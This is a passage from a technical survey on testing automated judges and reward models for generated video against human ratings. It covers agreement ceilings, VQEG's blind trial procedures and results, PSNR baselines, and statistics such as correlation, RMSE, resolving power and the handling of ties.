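Four votes per pair are enough to distinguish the two cases. At 66.9% agreement, 2–2 splits would occur on about 16% of pairs if all pairs were equally hard, and on about 25% if the pairs were a mixture of obvious ones and coin tosses. Three votes are too few because, with only two options, they must be either unanimous or 2–1, so the agreement rate already determines how often each occurs. *TripScore* (2025), which applies the same kind of noise model to judgments of travel plans, could use three-way agreement as a check because its raters had three possible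 answers. The model predicted that all three raters would agree on 59.4% of comparisons, and they agreed on 59.0%.

When a test has ten votes per pair, the ceiling on a judge's agreement with people can be calculated with hardly any modelling. *VBVR-Pro* (2026) derives ten votes on each pair from ten people's separate ratings, and gives a judge credit for the share of votes that match its answer. If six people prefer clip A and four prefer clip B, the highest possible credit is 0.6, and averaging this maximum over all pairs gives the ceiling. This ceiling is a little too high, because even ten coin tosses produce an average majority of 62%.

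As with ratings, the limit on agreement is lower when the generators are similar. In *IsoVRBench*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) had people compare three versions of one generator, each trained with a different reward model. Raters agreed on only 59.4% of pairs, which puts the limit for single votes between 59% and 72%. In another part of the study, the researchers deliberately degraded one clip in each pair, for example by shuffling its segments, and people identified the better clip 84% to 100% of the time, depending on the change. The low agreement about the three versions is therefore probably due more to small or debatable differences than to careless rating.

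The combined score in *MSBench* has more room for improvement. One rater's choice matched another's in 77.0% of comparisons without a tie, which puts the ceiling between 77% and 87%. The combined score reached only 67.1%. But the 77.0% comes from only 74 comparisons between raters, so it could easily be off by ten points.

### When a clip has no single true quality

The assumption that each clip has one true quality works better for compression damage, which few people like, than for style and mood, where tastes differ more. If half of all viewers give a clip a 5 and half give it a 1, collecting more votes will give a more precise estimate of the average, 3.0, even though nobody thinks the clip is a 3. A judge that predicted averages perfectly would correlate at almost 1.0 with a large panel's average scores, but its score for this clip would still be two points away from every individual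 viewer's.

Some of the disagreement in *WorldJen* appears to be of this kind. One rater, from the team that built the benchmark, voted on all 750 pairs twice and gave the same answer on 89.7% of them. Random slips alone would have produced about 67%. The evidence is weak because it comes from a single rater who might have remembered some answers, but the gap is large.

With stable tastes, the 79% figure still holds, but it means the average share of viewers on the more popular side. It limits only a judge that gives everyone the same answer. By the same formula, a judge fitted to the one repeat voter could match at most about 95% of that person's votes.

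*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) recommends recording and analysing disagreement that comes from people's beliefs and experience, rather than treating it as noise. Research on labelling emotions, reviewed in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026), goes further and rejects the idea that subjective tasks have a single correct label.

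### Predicting the spread of opinion

The judge could instead predict how ratings will be distributed. For the divisive clip, it would predict half 1s and half 5s rather than 3.0. A team could then compare that prediction with the actual votes using the *Wasserstein distance*, the smallest average number of points by which the predicted ratings would have to move to match the real ones. For the divisive clip, a prediction of all 3s has a distance of 2, even though its average is exactly right, while a prediction of half 2s and half 4s has a distance of 1.

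Zhai, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Human Sense*, applied the Wasserstein distance to reward models for video. Four annotators rated each of 8,799 clips, and the team separated the ratings on which they nearly agreed from the rest. The disputed share was 28.8% for whether the action matched the prompt and 42.9% for the quality of motion. The team trained a first scorer on the agreed ratings, used it to re-score the disputed clips, and filtered out low-scoring outliers. The final reward model predicts a distribution of scores, and its training penalises both the squared error and the Wasserstein distance from the corrected label.

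Excluding ties, adding the distance raised the model's accuracy in picking the better clip from 81.3% to 83.3% for action and from 86.1% to 87.9% for motion. The test set had only 100 pairs, so each gain is about two pairs.

The reward model predicts a distribution for each clip, but its training target is a single corrected label. The distribution closest to a single point has no spread, so the training does not teach the model how much people's opinions vary. Zhai and colleagues also consider high-variance ratings unsuitable for training, so they remove the original votes on clips that people disagree about before the reward model learns from them. They also use the Wasserstein distance to limit how far the generator drifts during training. The average score on seven automated measures was 69.6 with this limit and 68.0 with the usual one, but this limit compares the generator with a reference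 generator and does not involve human opinions.

To learn the real spread of viewers' opinions, a judge would need to train on all the votes for each clip, and each clip would need more than four. If viewers are evenly split on whether they like a clip, four raters will still all agree one time in eight, and the clip will look undisputed. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* identifies the same problem of estimating disagreement from too few labels.

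A team with a reliable forecast of viewers' opinions would still have to reduce it to one number to rank generators or train one with GRPO. The average can be the same for a clip that everyone finds mediocre and one that half the audience loves and half hates. Judging by the share of viewers who would give a 1 or a 2 favours the mediocre clip, while judging by the share who would give a 5 favours the divisive one. The team can calculate all three numbers from human ratings, but it has to decide which one its generator should improve.

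## Running a blind trial on unseen videos

A judge may match a panel closely only because its developers adjusted it until it did. To find out whether it works on other videos, a team has to test it on clips the developers had not seen when they finished it. VQEG has designed its trials around this requirement since the late 1990s.

### How VQEG keeps a trial blind

VQEG's *Test Plan for Evaluation of Video Quality Models* (2009) describes how to run a trial of judges for high-definition television. As in every VQEG trial, the participants first had to agree on the plan, and this one took more than four years to go from first draft to approval. The benefit is that a developer who has accepted the rules can hardly blame them for a bad result.

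The plan then set this order of work:

1. Independent laboratories choose the source videos, process them and have panels rate the results. They keep the clips and the ratings secret.
2. Developers hand in a working program by 18 August 2009, so that a laboratory can check that it runs. They may replace it until 8 September, and VQEG accepts nothing later, whatever the reason.
3. On 22 September, the developers receive the clips and ratings, run their own judges and submit the scores.
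4. The laboratories check these scores against the programs they already hold.
5. The laboratories calculate the statistics, and VQEG publishes a report.
6. ITU decides whether any judge is good enough to standardise.

Step 2 freezes the judge, and step 4 stops developers from secretly improving it afterwards. In the first television trial, laboratories re-ran the judges on 32 clips of their own choosing and required the scores to match within 0.1%. After the judges are submitted, the 2009 plan also allows a clip to be removed only if it clearly breaks the plan's rules, its source video is no longer on sale, or no participant at the meeting objects.

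Developers may offer source videos, but they have to share them with their competitors at least three months before the deadline, and the laboratories make the final choice. Developers may therefore recognize some of the footage, but they don't know which scenes will be used or how the laboratories will degrade them.

VQEG also spreads the rating over several laboratories and includes a common set of clips in every test. In its 2008 trial of judges for internet and mobile video, ratings of the common clips correlated at 0.94 or 0.95 between laboratories. Pinson and Wolf (2008), in *Techniques for Evaluating Objective Video Quality Models Using Overlapping Subjective Data Sets*, used these clips to convert the ratings from 13 or 14 separate tests at each picture size to a single scale. They did so because the judges' relative performance varied between tests, each of which had its own mix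 of scenes and faults.

Some of the organisers were not neutral. NTIA, whose engineers helped found VQEG, entered its own judge in both early television trials, and two of the seven editors of the 2003 report worked for NTIA. In a small company, the people who build a judge and the people who test it may share an office, so the secrecy and the checks matter even more.

### PSNR, the baseline to beat

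Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is a simple full-reference measure that VQEG uses as a benchmark. It starts from the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between the pixels of the original and those of the processed video. With brightness levels from 0 to 255,

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² / MSE).

If every pixel is off by five levels, the MSE is 25 and the PSNR is about 34 decibels. A higher PSNR means a smaller error. The formula doesn't account for how people see. Making the whole picture five levels brighter gives the same PSNR as making each pixel randomly five levels brighter or darker, although viewers would notice the random speckle much more easily.

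PSNR is easy to calculate, so a complicated judge that can't outperform it is of little use. The ITU has tended to use PSNR as the benchmark when deciding what to standardise, according to *VQEG Validation and ITU Standardization of Objective Perceptual Video Quality Metrics* (Brunnström, Hands and colleagues, 2009).

A baseline is useful only if it is tested fairly. Viewers barely notice when a picture moves by a few pixels, but the shift sharply lowers PSNR because the formula then compares the wrong pixels. For the high-definition trial, VQEG therefore specified a program that tries many small shifts in position and time, corrects brightness and contrast, and keeps the best PSNR it finds.

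### What happened in the trials

| Trial and year of report | Human tests | Judges with information from the original | No-reference judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television Phase I, 2000 | 4 | None standardised | One entry, left out of the results |
| Television Phase II, 2003 | 2 | Four full-reference judges standardised | All withdrawn |
| Multimedia, 2008 | 41 | Four full-reference and one reduced-reference judge standardised | Too weak to standardise |
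| Reduced- and no-reference television, 2009 | 2 | Some reduced-reference judges standardised | All withdrawn |
| High-definition television, 2010 | 6 | One full-reference and one reduced-reference judge standardised | All withdrawn |

Ten developers each submitted a judge to the first trial. According to VQEG's *Final Report from the Video Quality Experts Group* (2000), eight laboratories collected 26,715 viewer ratings of 20 source videos processed by 16 systems. The report gives results for nine of the ten judges. Depending on the statistic, seven or eight of them were statistically equivalent to one another and to PSNR. VQEG concluded that none could replace human testing.

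The design of the trial was partly responsible for the tie with PSNR. VQEG had put high-quality and low-quality clips into separate tests so that viewers would not squeeze all the good clips together at the top of the scale. As a result, each test covered a narrow range of quality. VQEG acknowledged in a later summary, *Full Reference Television Phase I (FRTV-I)*, that the data could not separate the judges well. The tie was therefore weak evidence that the judges were no better than PSNR, but it also gave ITU no reason to adopt them.

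The developers' comments in the 2000 report show why judges have to be frozen. KPN and Swisscom had trained their judge almost entirely on 50-hertz video, the European format, and were surprised by how much worse it did on 60-hertz video. They reported that after a simple retraining it did about equally well on both. NTIA found that its judge had exaggerated the damage in finely detailed scenes, and reported that a correction had removed all the large errors. These repairs may well have been sound, but the developers described them after seeing the trial's results, so only a new blind trial could confirm them.

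Eight developers began the second trial and six finished it. VQEG's *Final Report from the Video Quality Experts Group* (2003) covers two tests, each with a wide range of video quality. One used the 525-line format, common in North America and Japan, and the other used the 625-line format, common in Europe. The table gives each judge's Pearson correlation with viewers' ratings.

| Judge | 525-line test | 625-line test |
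|---|---|---|
| NTIA | 0.938 | 0.886 |
| British Telecom | 0.937 | 0.779 |
| Yonsei University | 0.857 | 0.870 |
| CPqD | 0.835 | 0.898 |
| NASA | 0.759 | 0.884 |
| Chiba University | 0.681 | 0.703 |
| PSNR | 0.804 | 0.733 |

Four judges correlated better than PSNR in both tests. ITU went on to standardise four, including those of NTIA and British Telecom.

A single test would have been misleading about two of the judges. British Telecom's almost matched the best on 525-line video but came fifth of six on 625-line video. NASA's did worse than PSNR on 525-line video but almost matched NTIA's on 625-line video. The two tests also used different scenes, compression settings and viewers, so we can't tell from the table which difference mattered. Either way, a judge that reaches a correlation of 0.94 on one unseen set may score lower on the next.

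The multimedia trial was far larger, involving 13 laboratories in 11 countries. It comprised 41 tests of 166 clips each. Tests at the same picture size shared 30 of those clips, so the trial used about 5,700 different clips.

Even a standardised judge may have only a modest lead over PSNR. ITU's *Objective perceptual video quality measurement techniques for broadcasting applications using HDTV* (2012) describes the full-reference judge, made by the company SwissQual, that passed the high-definition trial. Across the six tests combined, its correlation with viewers' ratings was 0.87 and its typical error was 0.56 points, compared with 0.78 and 0.71 for PSNR. Its advantage over PSNR was statistically significant in only four of the six individual tests.

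### The record of judges that see no original

Nearly all judges of generated video are no-reference, and such judges have the worst record in VQEG's trials. The only one in the 2000 trial came from a group in Braunschweig, Germany. It was designed for MPEG compression, and the group ran it on only eight of the 16 conditions. VQEG left out its results because the plan required all 16, though the group's later summary describes the judge as withdrawn. Developers then withdrew every no-reference judge from the 2003, 2009 and 2010 trials. VQEG's *Multimedia Phase I* says there is no standard for these judges because their performance was too low.

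VQEG's 2009 plan let developers withdraw a judge after seeing its results, and the report would not mention its scores. The withdrawn judges' scores are therefore unknown. Poor performance is the most likely reason for withdrawing, and leaving out those scores makes the field look better than it was.

No-reference judges also had a harder task than full-reference judges. In the later trials, VQEG compared full-reference judges' predictions with hidden-reference scores, which leave out viewers' opinion of the scene itself. No-reference judges had to predict the plain mean opinion score (MOS), which includes that opinion. Judges of generated video have even more to predict, because ratings may also depend on the prompt and on whether the events are plausible.

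It is unclear whether a no-reference judge that uses only the pixels has passed a comparable trial since 2010. VQEG lists two later trials. One tested judges that combine the picture with the compressed data stream, and the other, run jointly with ITU, developed judges for streaming that use various kinds of input. Neither entry mentions an approved pixel-only no-reference judge, and ITU was still preparing its general Recommendation for no-reference measurement in December 2025.

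The old trials can't show that current no-reference judges would fail, because today's neural networks are far more capable than the programs of 2010. But the trials do show that a developer's own results may not carry over to unseen clips. Developers paid a fee to enter the high-definition trial, so they presumably had results that made them expect to do well, yet not one no-reference judge did well enough on the unseen clips to stay in the trial. The developer of a new judge for generated video may have equally encouraging results, and those results need the same kind of test.

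### What an approval covers

ITU approves a judge for particular uses. The Recommendation for SwissQual's judge lists what the trial included: four formats with 1,080 lines, data rates from 1 to 30 megabits per second, two types of compression (MPEG-2 and H.264), lost data packets, and freezes of up to two seconds. If new technology produces faults that were not in the trial, ITU warns that the judge may give wrong results and requires a test with human viewers. It also rules out using the judge to replace human testing.

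A comparable statement for a reward model would name the generators and versions that made the test clips, the kinds of prompt, the length and size of the clips, and the questions that raters answered. A judge tested on five-second clips of single actions would not be approved for thirty-second stories with several shots. The statement would go out of date much faster than one for television because new generators keep introducing new faults.

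VQEG sets a similar limit on the use of its data. It has released ratings and many of the clips from several trials, and researchers use them to train new judges. In *High Definition Television (HDTV)*, VQEG warns against comparing these judges with the ones in the trial. If a new judge trained on the released clips reaches a correlation of 0.90 on them, it has not beaten SwissQual's 0.87, because SwissQual's developers had to submit their judge before they saw the clips. VQEG also kept one of the six sets of clips private, so researchers can't test a new judge on all six.

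### How developers test reward models

Developers of reward models often use a weaker test. They commission one round of ratings, train on some of the clips and test on the rest. The test clips are new to the judge, but they come from the same generators as the training clips, and the same raters graded them under the same instructions. If the judge learns a taste that those raters happen to share, the test will count this as accuracy. The same happens if the best generator in the set always makes clips of a particular size and the judge learns to favour that size.

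*VideoScore2* goes further, testing its reward model on four outside benchmarks as well as its own "in-domain" one. The outside benchmarks are a better test of whether the judge works on unfamiliar clips and with unfamiliar raters. But they were already public, so only a team's own discipline prevents it from checking its results on them, adjusting the judge and trying again.

Repeated checking does the most harm when the test set is small. With the 100 test pairs in *Aligning Human Sense*, the margin of error on the reward model's accuracy is about seven points either way. Suppose a team trains ten versions of a judge, all with a true accuracy of 83% and with unrelated errors, and tests each on 100 pairs. The best version will score about 89% on average, by luck. If the team publishes that version and its score, readers will expect an accuracy that the judge won't reach on new clips.

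Judges that need no training on ratings can have the same problem. For *VGI-Bench*, one team designed the judge, collected the human rankings and decided which pairs to discard. Discarding pairs on which annotators contradict each other is reasonable, but it also removes some of the hardest cases. In a VQEG trial, the participants would have agreed on that rule beforehand and given the judge's instructions to an independent laboratory before anyone compared the judge's answers with people's.

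### A trial that a small team could run

Suppose a company has trained a reward model on ratings of clips from eight generators and wants to use it to train its own new generator. It can copy the inexpensive parts of VQEG's procedure, though it can't hire eight laboratories.

1. **One person holds the videos.** This custodian has not worked on the judge or the generator, and ideally comes from outside the company. Nobody else sees the test prompts, clips or ratings until the judge's scores are final.
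2. **The custodian, the judge's developers and the manager who will decide on its use agree on a written plan.** It fixes the questions for raters, the screening rule, the statistics, the baselines, and the result that the judge has to achieve.
3. **The developers hand over the frozen judge.** For a VLM judge, this includes its instructions, its viewing conditions and the formula that turns its answers into a score.
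4. **The custodian writes 90 new prompts and locks 30 of them away.** Four generators each make one clip from each of the other 60, which gives 240 clips.
5. **Twenty-four raters grade every clip.** At 23 seconds per clip, this takes each rater about 92 minutes, or four short sessions, and the whole panel about 37 hours.
6. **The custodian runs the judge and the baselines on all 240 clips and saves every raw answer.** Only then do the developers receive the clips and ratings.
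7. **The custodian reports the result to everyone who agreed the plan, even if the judge fails.** VQEG's rule on withdrawals is one that the company should not copy.

If the judge runs on another company's servers, the developers can't give it to the custodian. The custodian should then record the exact version and score all the clips within a day or so, in case the provider updates the judge. VQEG's 0.1% check won't work for a judge whose scores vary by chance, but scoring a sample of clips several times will show how much the scores vary.

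Two of the four generators should come from the eight in the training data. The other two should be unfamiliar to the judge. One is the company's new generator, since the company wants to use the judge on it, and the other should be a recent generator from a different developer. If the training data include an older version of the company's generator, the new version probably shares some of its faults and so is not entirely unfamiliar.

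Generated video has no original to compare against, so PSNR can't serve as the baseline, but two other baselines would do a similar job. The first is a formula, fitted to the training ratings, that predicts quality from only the clip's resolution, frame rate and length. A judge that can't beat this formula may have learned only to recognise expensive generators. The second is a general vision-language model given a one-sentence instruction to grade the clip. If the reward model does no better than this, the company has gained nothing from its ratings.

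After the trial, the developers will study the errors and improve the judge, as VQEG's entrants did in 2000. The 30 reserve prompts allow a first check of the improved version on clips that nobody has seen. This is much easier than in television, where a new test meant finding, buying or filming more footage. The custodian can also include about twenty clips from the first trial in the second, like VQEG's common set, to check whether the new raters use the scale as the first raters did.

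The company should look at the results for the familiar and unfamiliar generators separately. If the judge beats both baselines only on the familiar pair, it may still be useful for sorting clips from those two generators, but the company has no good reason to train its new generator on the scores. If the judge also beats both baselines on the unfamiliar pair, the company has evidence that it can start training with this judge on the kinds of prompts and clips in the trial.

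## Statistics for comparing a judge with people

After a blind trial, the custodian has two scores for every clip, one from the panel and one from the judge. Several statistics describe how well the two match, and a judge can do well on one and badly on another. A team should choose statistics based on how it will use the judge.

### Fitting a curve first

Panels usually rate clips from 1 to 5, while a judge's scores may run from 0 to 1 or have no fixed limits. VQEG therefore converts the judge's scores to the human scale before calculating errors. A straight line often fits badly because viewers squeeze their ratings together near the ends of the scale, a weakness that VQEG does not expect a judge to copy. In its 2009 plan for high-definition television, the conversion is a cubic curve,

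predicted MOS = ax³ + bx² + cx + d,

where x is the judge's score, and a program chooses a, b, c and d to fit the panel's ratings as closely as possible. The curve has to be monotonic, meaning that it never changes direction. It can stretch or squeeze the judge's scale, but it can't reshuffle the clips.

Under the plan for the first television trial, VQEG's *Evaluation of new methods for objective testing of video quality* (1998), analysts were to try three types of curve for each judge and keep the one that fitted best. In 2009 the same software fitted the same type of curve for every judge, although developers had two weeks to submit better coefficients.

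VQEG fits the curve to the same ratings that it uses to test the judge. With well over a hundred clips, fitting four coefficients can't make a judge look much more accurate than it is. But a team with only the average scores of six generators would be fitting four coefficients to six points, and even a poor judge could look accurate.

Fitting also hides errors of scale, so a team that plans to reject every clip with a predicted MOS below 3 should fit the curve on one set of clips and test the same curve on another.

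### Correlation, error and outliers

If xᵢ is the panel's MOS for clip i and yᵢ is the judge's prediction, the **Pearson correlation** is

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²),

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages. To get a 95% confidence interval, VQEG converts r to z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), adds and subtracts 1.96 / √(N − 3), and converts the two results back. Each test in the 2009 plan had N = 153 clips, not counting the originals. A correlation of 0.87 on that many clips has an interval from 0.83 to 0.90.

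Constant errors don't lower the Pearson correlation, so a judge that scores every clip exactly one point too low can still reach 1.

The **Spearman correlation** uses ranks instead of scores. If there are no ties, and dᵢ is the difference between a clip's two ranks,

ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (N(N² − 1)).

Fitting a rising curve to the judge's scores doesn't change the rank correlation, because the clips stay in the same order. But ranks don't record how far apart the clips are. If a judge swaps two clips that are next to each other in people's ranking, the correlation falls by the same amount whether people rated them 4.5 and 4.4 or 4.5 and 2.0. VQEG included rank correlation in 1998 but left it out of the 2009 plan.

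The **root-mean-square error** is in points of the human scale:

RMSE = √(Σ(xᵢ − yᵢ)² / (N − d)).

Here d is the number of coefficients in the fitted curve, which is four for the cubic. Subtracting it corrects for the help the judge got from the fitting. RMSE doesn't show where the errors are. On 100 clips, an error of half a point on every clip gives almost the same RMSE as an error of 2.5 points on four clips and none on the rest. A judge with the second pattern of errors might be fine for ranking generators, but it would be dangerous as a filter if those four clips were the ones with mangled faces.

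The **outlier ratio** is the share of clips on which the judge's score differs from the MOS by more than twice the standard error of the MOS. It depends on panel size. With the vote variance of 0.51 from VQEG's high-definition data, the limit is 0.29 points for 24 ratings per clip and 0.58 for six. A judge that is off by 0.4 points on every clip would therefore have an outlier ratio of 100% with the larger panel and 0% with the smaller one. VQEG dropped the outlier ratio in 2009 and made RMSE its main statistic.

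*VideoScore2* compares judges' scores with human grades from 1 to 5. The results in the table, for three judges on physical and common-sense consistency, show how far these measures can diverge.

| Judge | Exactly the human grade | Within one point | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoScore2 | 39.1% | 88.0% | 0.53 |
| VideoScore 1.1 | 38.9% | 87.0% | 0.47 |
| UnifiedReward | 22.8% | 68.0% | 0.54 |

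UnifiedReward has the highest correlation but matches the human grade much less often. It may grade too harshly or too generously, which a fitted curve could correct. He and colleagues didn't fit curves to the human grades. They left UnifiedReward's grades unchanged because they already ran from 1 to 5, and they converted the scores of several other judges by assuming a normal distribution and cutting it into five equal shares. The accuracies therefore depend on the conversion as well as the judge.

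A program that gave every clip a 3 would be within one point on all clips that people graded 2, 3 or 4. Readers can't tell how good the 88% in the "within one point" column is without that program's score for comparison.

### Is one judge really better than another?

To compare two judges, VQEG squares both RMSEs, divides the larger by the smaller, and checks the result against the F-distribution, which describes how much such ratios vary by chance. With 153 clips and a cubic curve, the ratio has to exceed about 1.31 for the difference to be significant, so the worse judge's RMSE must be at least 14% higher. For example, an RMSE of 0.71 is significantly worse than one of 0.56 (a ratio of 1.61), but an RMSE of 0.62 is not (1.23).

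The F-test treats the two sets of errors as independent, but both judges score the same clips and often make mistakes on the same ones, so the test tends to miss real differences. Resampling is a good alternative. A program draws a new set of clips at random from the old one, allowing repeats, recalculates both RMSEs, and does this a thousand times. For generated video, it should draw whole prompts instead of single clips, because clips made from the same prompt tend to be difficult in the same ways.

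Comparing many judges also makes false alarms more likely. Ten judges form 45 pairs, so if each comparison has a one-in-twenty chance of a false alarm, about two pairs will appear to differ even if all ten are equally good. ITU's *Methods, metrics and procedures for statistical evaluation, qualification and comparison* (2020), better known as P.1401, includes a significance test for multiple comparisons and a version of RMSE that allows for uncertainty in the human ratings. ITU lists this edition as in force.

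### Resolving power and three kinds of mistake

None of these statistics tells an engineer whether a difference of 0.1 between two scores means anything. ITU's *Methodological framework for specifying accuracy and cross-calibration of video quality metrics* (2004), or BT.1676, answers that question with a judge's *resolving power*. J.149 is the counterpart from ITU's telecommunication branch. The method works as follows:

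1. Fit the curve, and put both sets of scores on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. Take every possible pair of clips. For each pair, divide the difference between the two mean opinion scores by its standard error, √(V₁/n₁ + V₂/n₂), where V is the variance of a clip's ratings and n is their number.
3. Convert the result to the probability that the clip the judge scored as worse really is worse in viewers' eyes.
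4. Group the pairs by how far apart the judge's scores are, using 19 overlapping bins that each cover a tenth of the range, and average the probabilities in each bin.
5. Find the smallest difference in score at which the average probability reaches a chosen level, such as 95%.

Suppose two clips have mean opinion scores of 3.9 and 3.5, with 24 ratings each and a vote variance of 0.51. The standard error of the difference is 0.21, so the probability that viewers really prefer the first clip is about 97%. If the scores were 0.2 points apart, the probability would be 83%.

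A resolving power of 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale equals 0.4 points on a five-point scale. On the judge's own scale it varies, because the fitted curve is not straight. Viewers can notice a small difference in the judge's score where the curve is steep, but may not notice even a large one where it is flat.

Resolving power also depends on the panel. With only three ratings per clip, the probabilities in step 3 stay closer to 50%, so the same judge appears to have coarser resolving power. A team should therefore compare judges' resolving power only when it is calculated from the same ratings.

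The second part of ITU's method classifies the judge's mistakes. The analyst sets one threshold for when viewers' ratings of two clips differ significantly and another for when the judge's scores count as different. Each pair of clips then falls into one of nine cells.

| | Viewers prefer A | Viewers see no difference | Viewers prefer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge prefers A | Correct | False differentiation | False ranking |
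| Judge calls a tie | False tie | Correct | False tie |
| Judge prefers B | False ranking | False differentiation | Correct |

ITU considers false rankings the worst mistake and false ties usually the least harmful. Raising the judge's threshold reduces false rankings and false differentiations but adds false ties. In ITU's made-up example, viewers see no significant difference in 48% of pairs. A judge with a threshold so high that it scores every pair as a tie would be right 48% of the time, even if it had no ability to judge video. ITU suggests choosing the threshold that gives the most correct decisions, or the one that gives the lowest total of mistakes when each kind is weighted by how harmful it is.

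A panel can also find no difference because it has too few raters to detect one. With three ratings per clip, many of a judge's false differentiations may be real differences that the panel missed.

Krasula and colleagues proposed two related tests in 2016 that need neither a fitted curve nor a threshold for the judge. The analyst labels a pair of clips "different" if viewers rated the two significantly differently, and "similar" if they did not. The first test measures how often the judge's scores are further apart on a randomly chosen "different" pair than on a randomly chosen "similar" one, where 50% is chance. The second uses only the "different" pairs and measures how often the judge and viewers rate the same clip higher. A judge can pass the second test and fail the first if it ranks clearly different clips correctly but also gives very different scores to clips that look equally good.

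### Accuracy and ties in pair votes

When people vote on pairs, the simplest statistic is accuracy, the share of votes or pairs on which the judge picks the same clip as the voters. Its meaning depends on what guessing would achieve. If one generator wins 80% of its comparisons, a program that always picks that generator by name will be right on 80% of them.

Chance-corrected agreement allows for this:

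corrected agreement = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

In *WorldJen*, raters agreed with one another on 66.9% of pairs. If both answers were equally common, chance agreement would be 50%, and agreement corrected for chance would be 0.34. *WorldJen* reports a Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance, of 0.273. Alpha would be that low if, for example, one answer had received 65% of the votes, because chance agreement would then be 54.5%. By convention 0.273 counts as "fair" agreement, but that label doesn't show whether the votes are good enough for a particular purpose.

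Ties also complicate the comparison. He et al. tested judges on VideoGen-Reward-Bench, a public set of 25,234 pairs in which people could call a tie. If a judge gave decimal scores, He et al. counted two clips as tied when their scores differed by no more than 5% of the judge's range. The table shows four judges' accuracy on visual quality, with and without the pairs that people called ties.

| Judge | All pairs | Without people's ties |
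|---|---|---|
| VideoReward | 53.2% | 75.6% |
| VideoScore 1.1 | 47.4% | 30.8% |
| DeQA-Score | 41.1% | 69.6% |
| VideoScore2 | 37.4% | 63.1% |

Dropping the ties moves VideoScore 1.1 from second to second-last among the thirteen judges and versions in the full results. Random guessing would get 50% on the remaining pairs, so this judge probably called ties on many pairs where people had a preference.

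If the same tie rule applied in both columns, people must have called a tie on at least 41% of the pairs, because with fewer ties VideoScore2 would have scored above 37.4% even if it had got every tie wrong. A program that always answered "tie" would therefore have beaten VideoScore2 in the first column, though it would have scored zero in the second.

Even rounding can change the result. With decimal scores, VideoScore2 reached 50.6% on preference pairs from another dataset, T2VQA-DB. With whole grades, which produce many more ties, it reached only 30.2%. On single clips, whole grades matched human grades slightly better than decimal scores did.

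The decimal scores are also flawed because the published formula multiplies the most likely grade by the probability that the model gives it, which mixes quality with confidence. A clip with a 60% chance of a 4 scores 2.4, while a clip with a 90% chance of a 3 scores 2.7, so the clip with the lower grade ranks higher. Averaging all five grades, weighted by their probabilities, would avoid this.

A report on pairwise votes should give the share of pairs that people called ties, the judge's accuracy on the other pairs when it must pick a winner, and the rule the judge uses to call a tie. The team should set that rule on separate data, since adjusting it on the test pairs can raise the measured accuracy without improving the judge.

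### A perfect ranking of six generators

*WorldJen* (May 2026) compares a VLM judge with people. Six generators each made one video from each of 50 prompts, which gives 15 pairs of videos per prompt and 750 pairs in all. Seven annotators cast 2,696 votes on these pairs, and three of them voted on all 750.

The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, answered ten questions on each applicable dimension of each video, with grades from 1 to 5. For every prompt, the generator with the higher average grade won the pair. The team then turned both the human votes and the judge's wins into Bradley-Terry scores, on a scale where 1500 is the middle and

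P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400)).

The last column of the table is the ranking by the quality score of VBench, the suite of fixed metrics, on the same videos.

| Generator | Human score | Judge's score | Human rank | Judge's rank | VBench rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 1614 | 1652 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Kling 2.6 Pro | 1572 | 1628 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Wan 2.2 A14B | 1518 | 1509 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
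| LTX-2 | 1479 | 1504 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Hunyuan 1.5 | 1462 | 1433 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Wan 2.1 1.3B | 1355 | 1274 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The judge and the people rank all six generators in the same order, so the Spearman correlation is 1.0. The team gives the probability of this happening by chance as 0.0014, or one in 720, because six generators can be ordered in 720 ways. That probability would be right for a judge that knew nothing about the generators and was equally likely to produce any order.

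The team itself divides the generators into three tiers, with two at the top, three in the middle and one at the bottom, and advises reading the result as agreement about tiers. Suppose a judge can recognise the tiers but guesses the order within each. There are 2 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 12 possible orders, so it gets the full order right one time in twelve. In the worst case, it swaps the top two and reverses the middle three. The squared rank differences then add up to 1 + 1 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 0 = 10, and

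ρ = 1 − 6 × 10 / (6 × 35) = 0.71.

Such a judge would score 0.86 on average. A correlation of 1.0 is therefore good evidence that the judge can tell a small, older generator from the best commercial ones, but weak evidence that it can rank close competitors.

The team's repeat tests support this reading. When the team ran the same judge again on the same videos, LTX-2 and Hunyuan swapped places, which lowered the correlation with people to 0.94. Given the same questions, Gemma 4, an open model, put every generator in the right tier, but its correlation was only 0.77. One of its errors was placing Kling above Veo by a tenth of a point, when the six generators' scores span more than 250 points.

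The human ranking is also less certain than it looks. Its published confidence intervals of about ±20 points come from resampling votes as if they were independent, but several people voted on the same pairs of videos. For the judge, the team resampled prompts and got intervals of about ±55 to ±69 points. Resampling prompts would probably widen the human intervals too. In the human scores, the top and middle tiers are only 54 points apart, not much more than the 42 points between Veo and Kling.

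The benchmark's developers ran this comparison, and one of them cast 750 of the votes, or 27.8%. That person was also the rater who gave the same answer on 89.7% of repeated pairs. Deliberate favouritism is unlikely, because the voting page hid the generators' names and three outside annotators cast 61.1% of the votes. But a developer may share the team's ideas about what makes a good video, and the judge's questions reflect those ideas. The team has released the votes with a code for each rater, so other researchers can check whether removing the developer's votes changes the ranking.

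### Good at ranking generators, weak on single videos

The team also tested whether the judge's grades could predict individual votes. Using 1,653 votes on 30 of the prompts, they fitted a weight for each of the 16 dimensions so that the weighted grades matched people's choices as closely as possible. On the 1,043 votes about the other 20 prompts, this weighted score predicted the winner 62.6% of the time, below the 67% to 79% that a perfect judge could reach.

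It is also no better than a program that ignores the videos and always chooses the higher-ranked generator. Based on the human scores in the table, such a program would match about 65% of votes if every pair of generators received the same number of votes. This estimate is slightly too high because the human scores are based partly on the held-out votes. Still, there is no sign that the judge's grades, after fitting to human votes, predict people's preferences better than the generators' names do.

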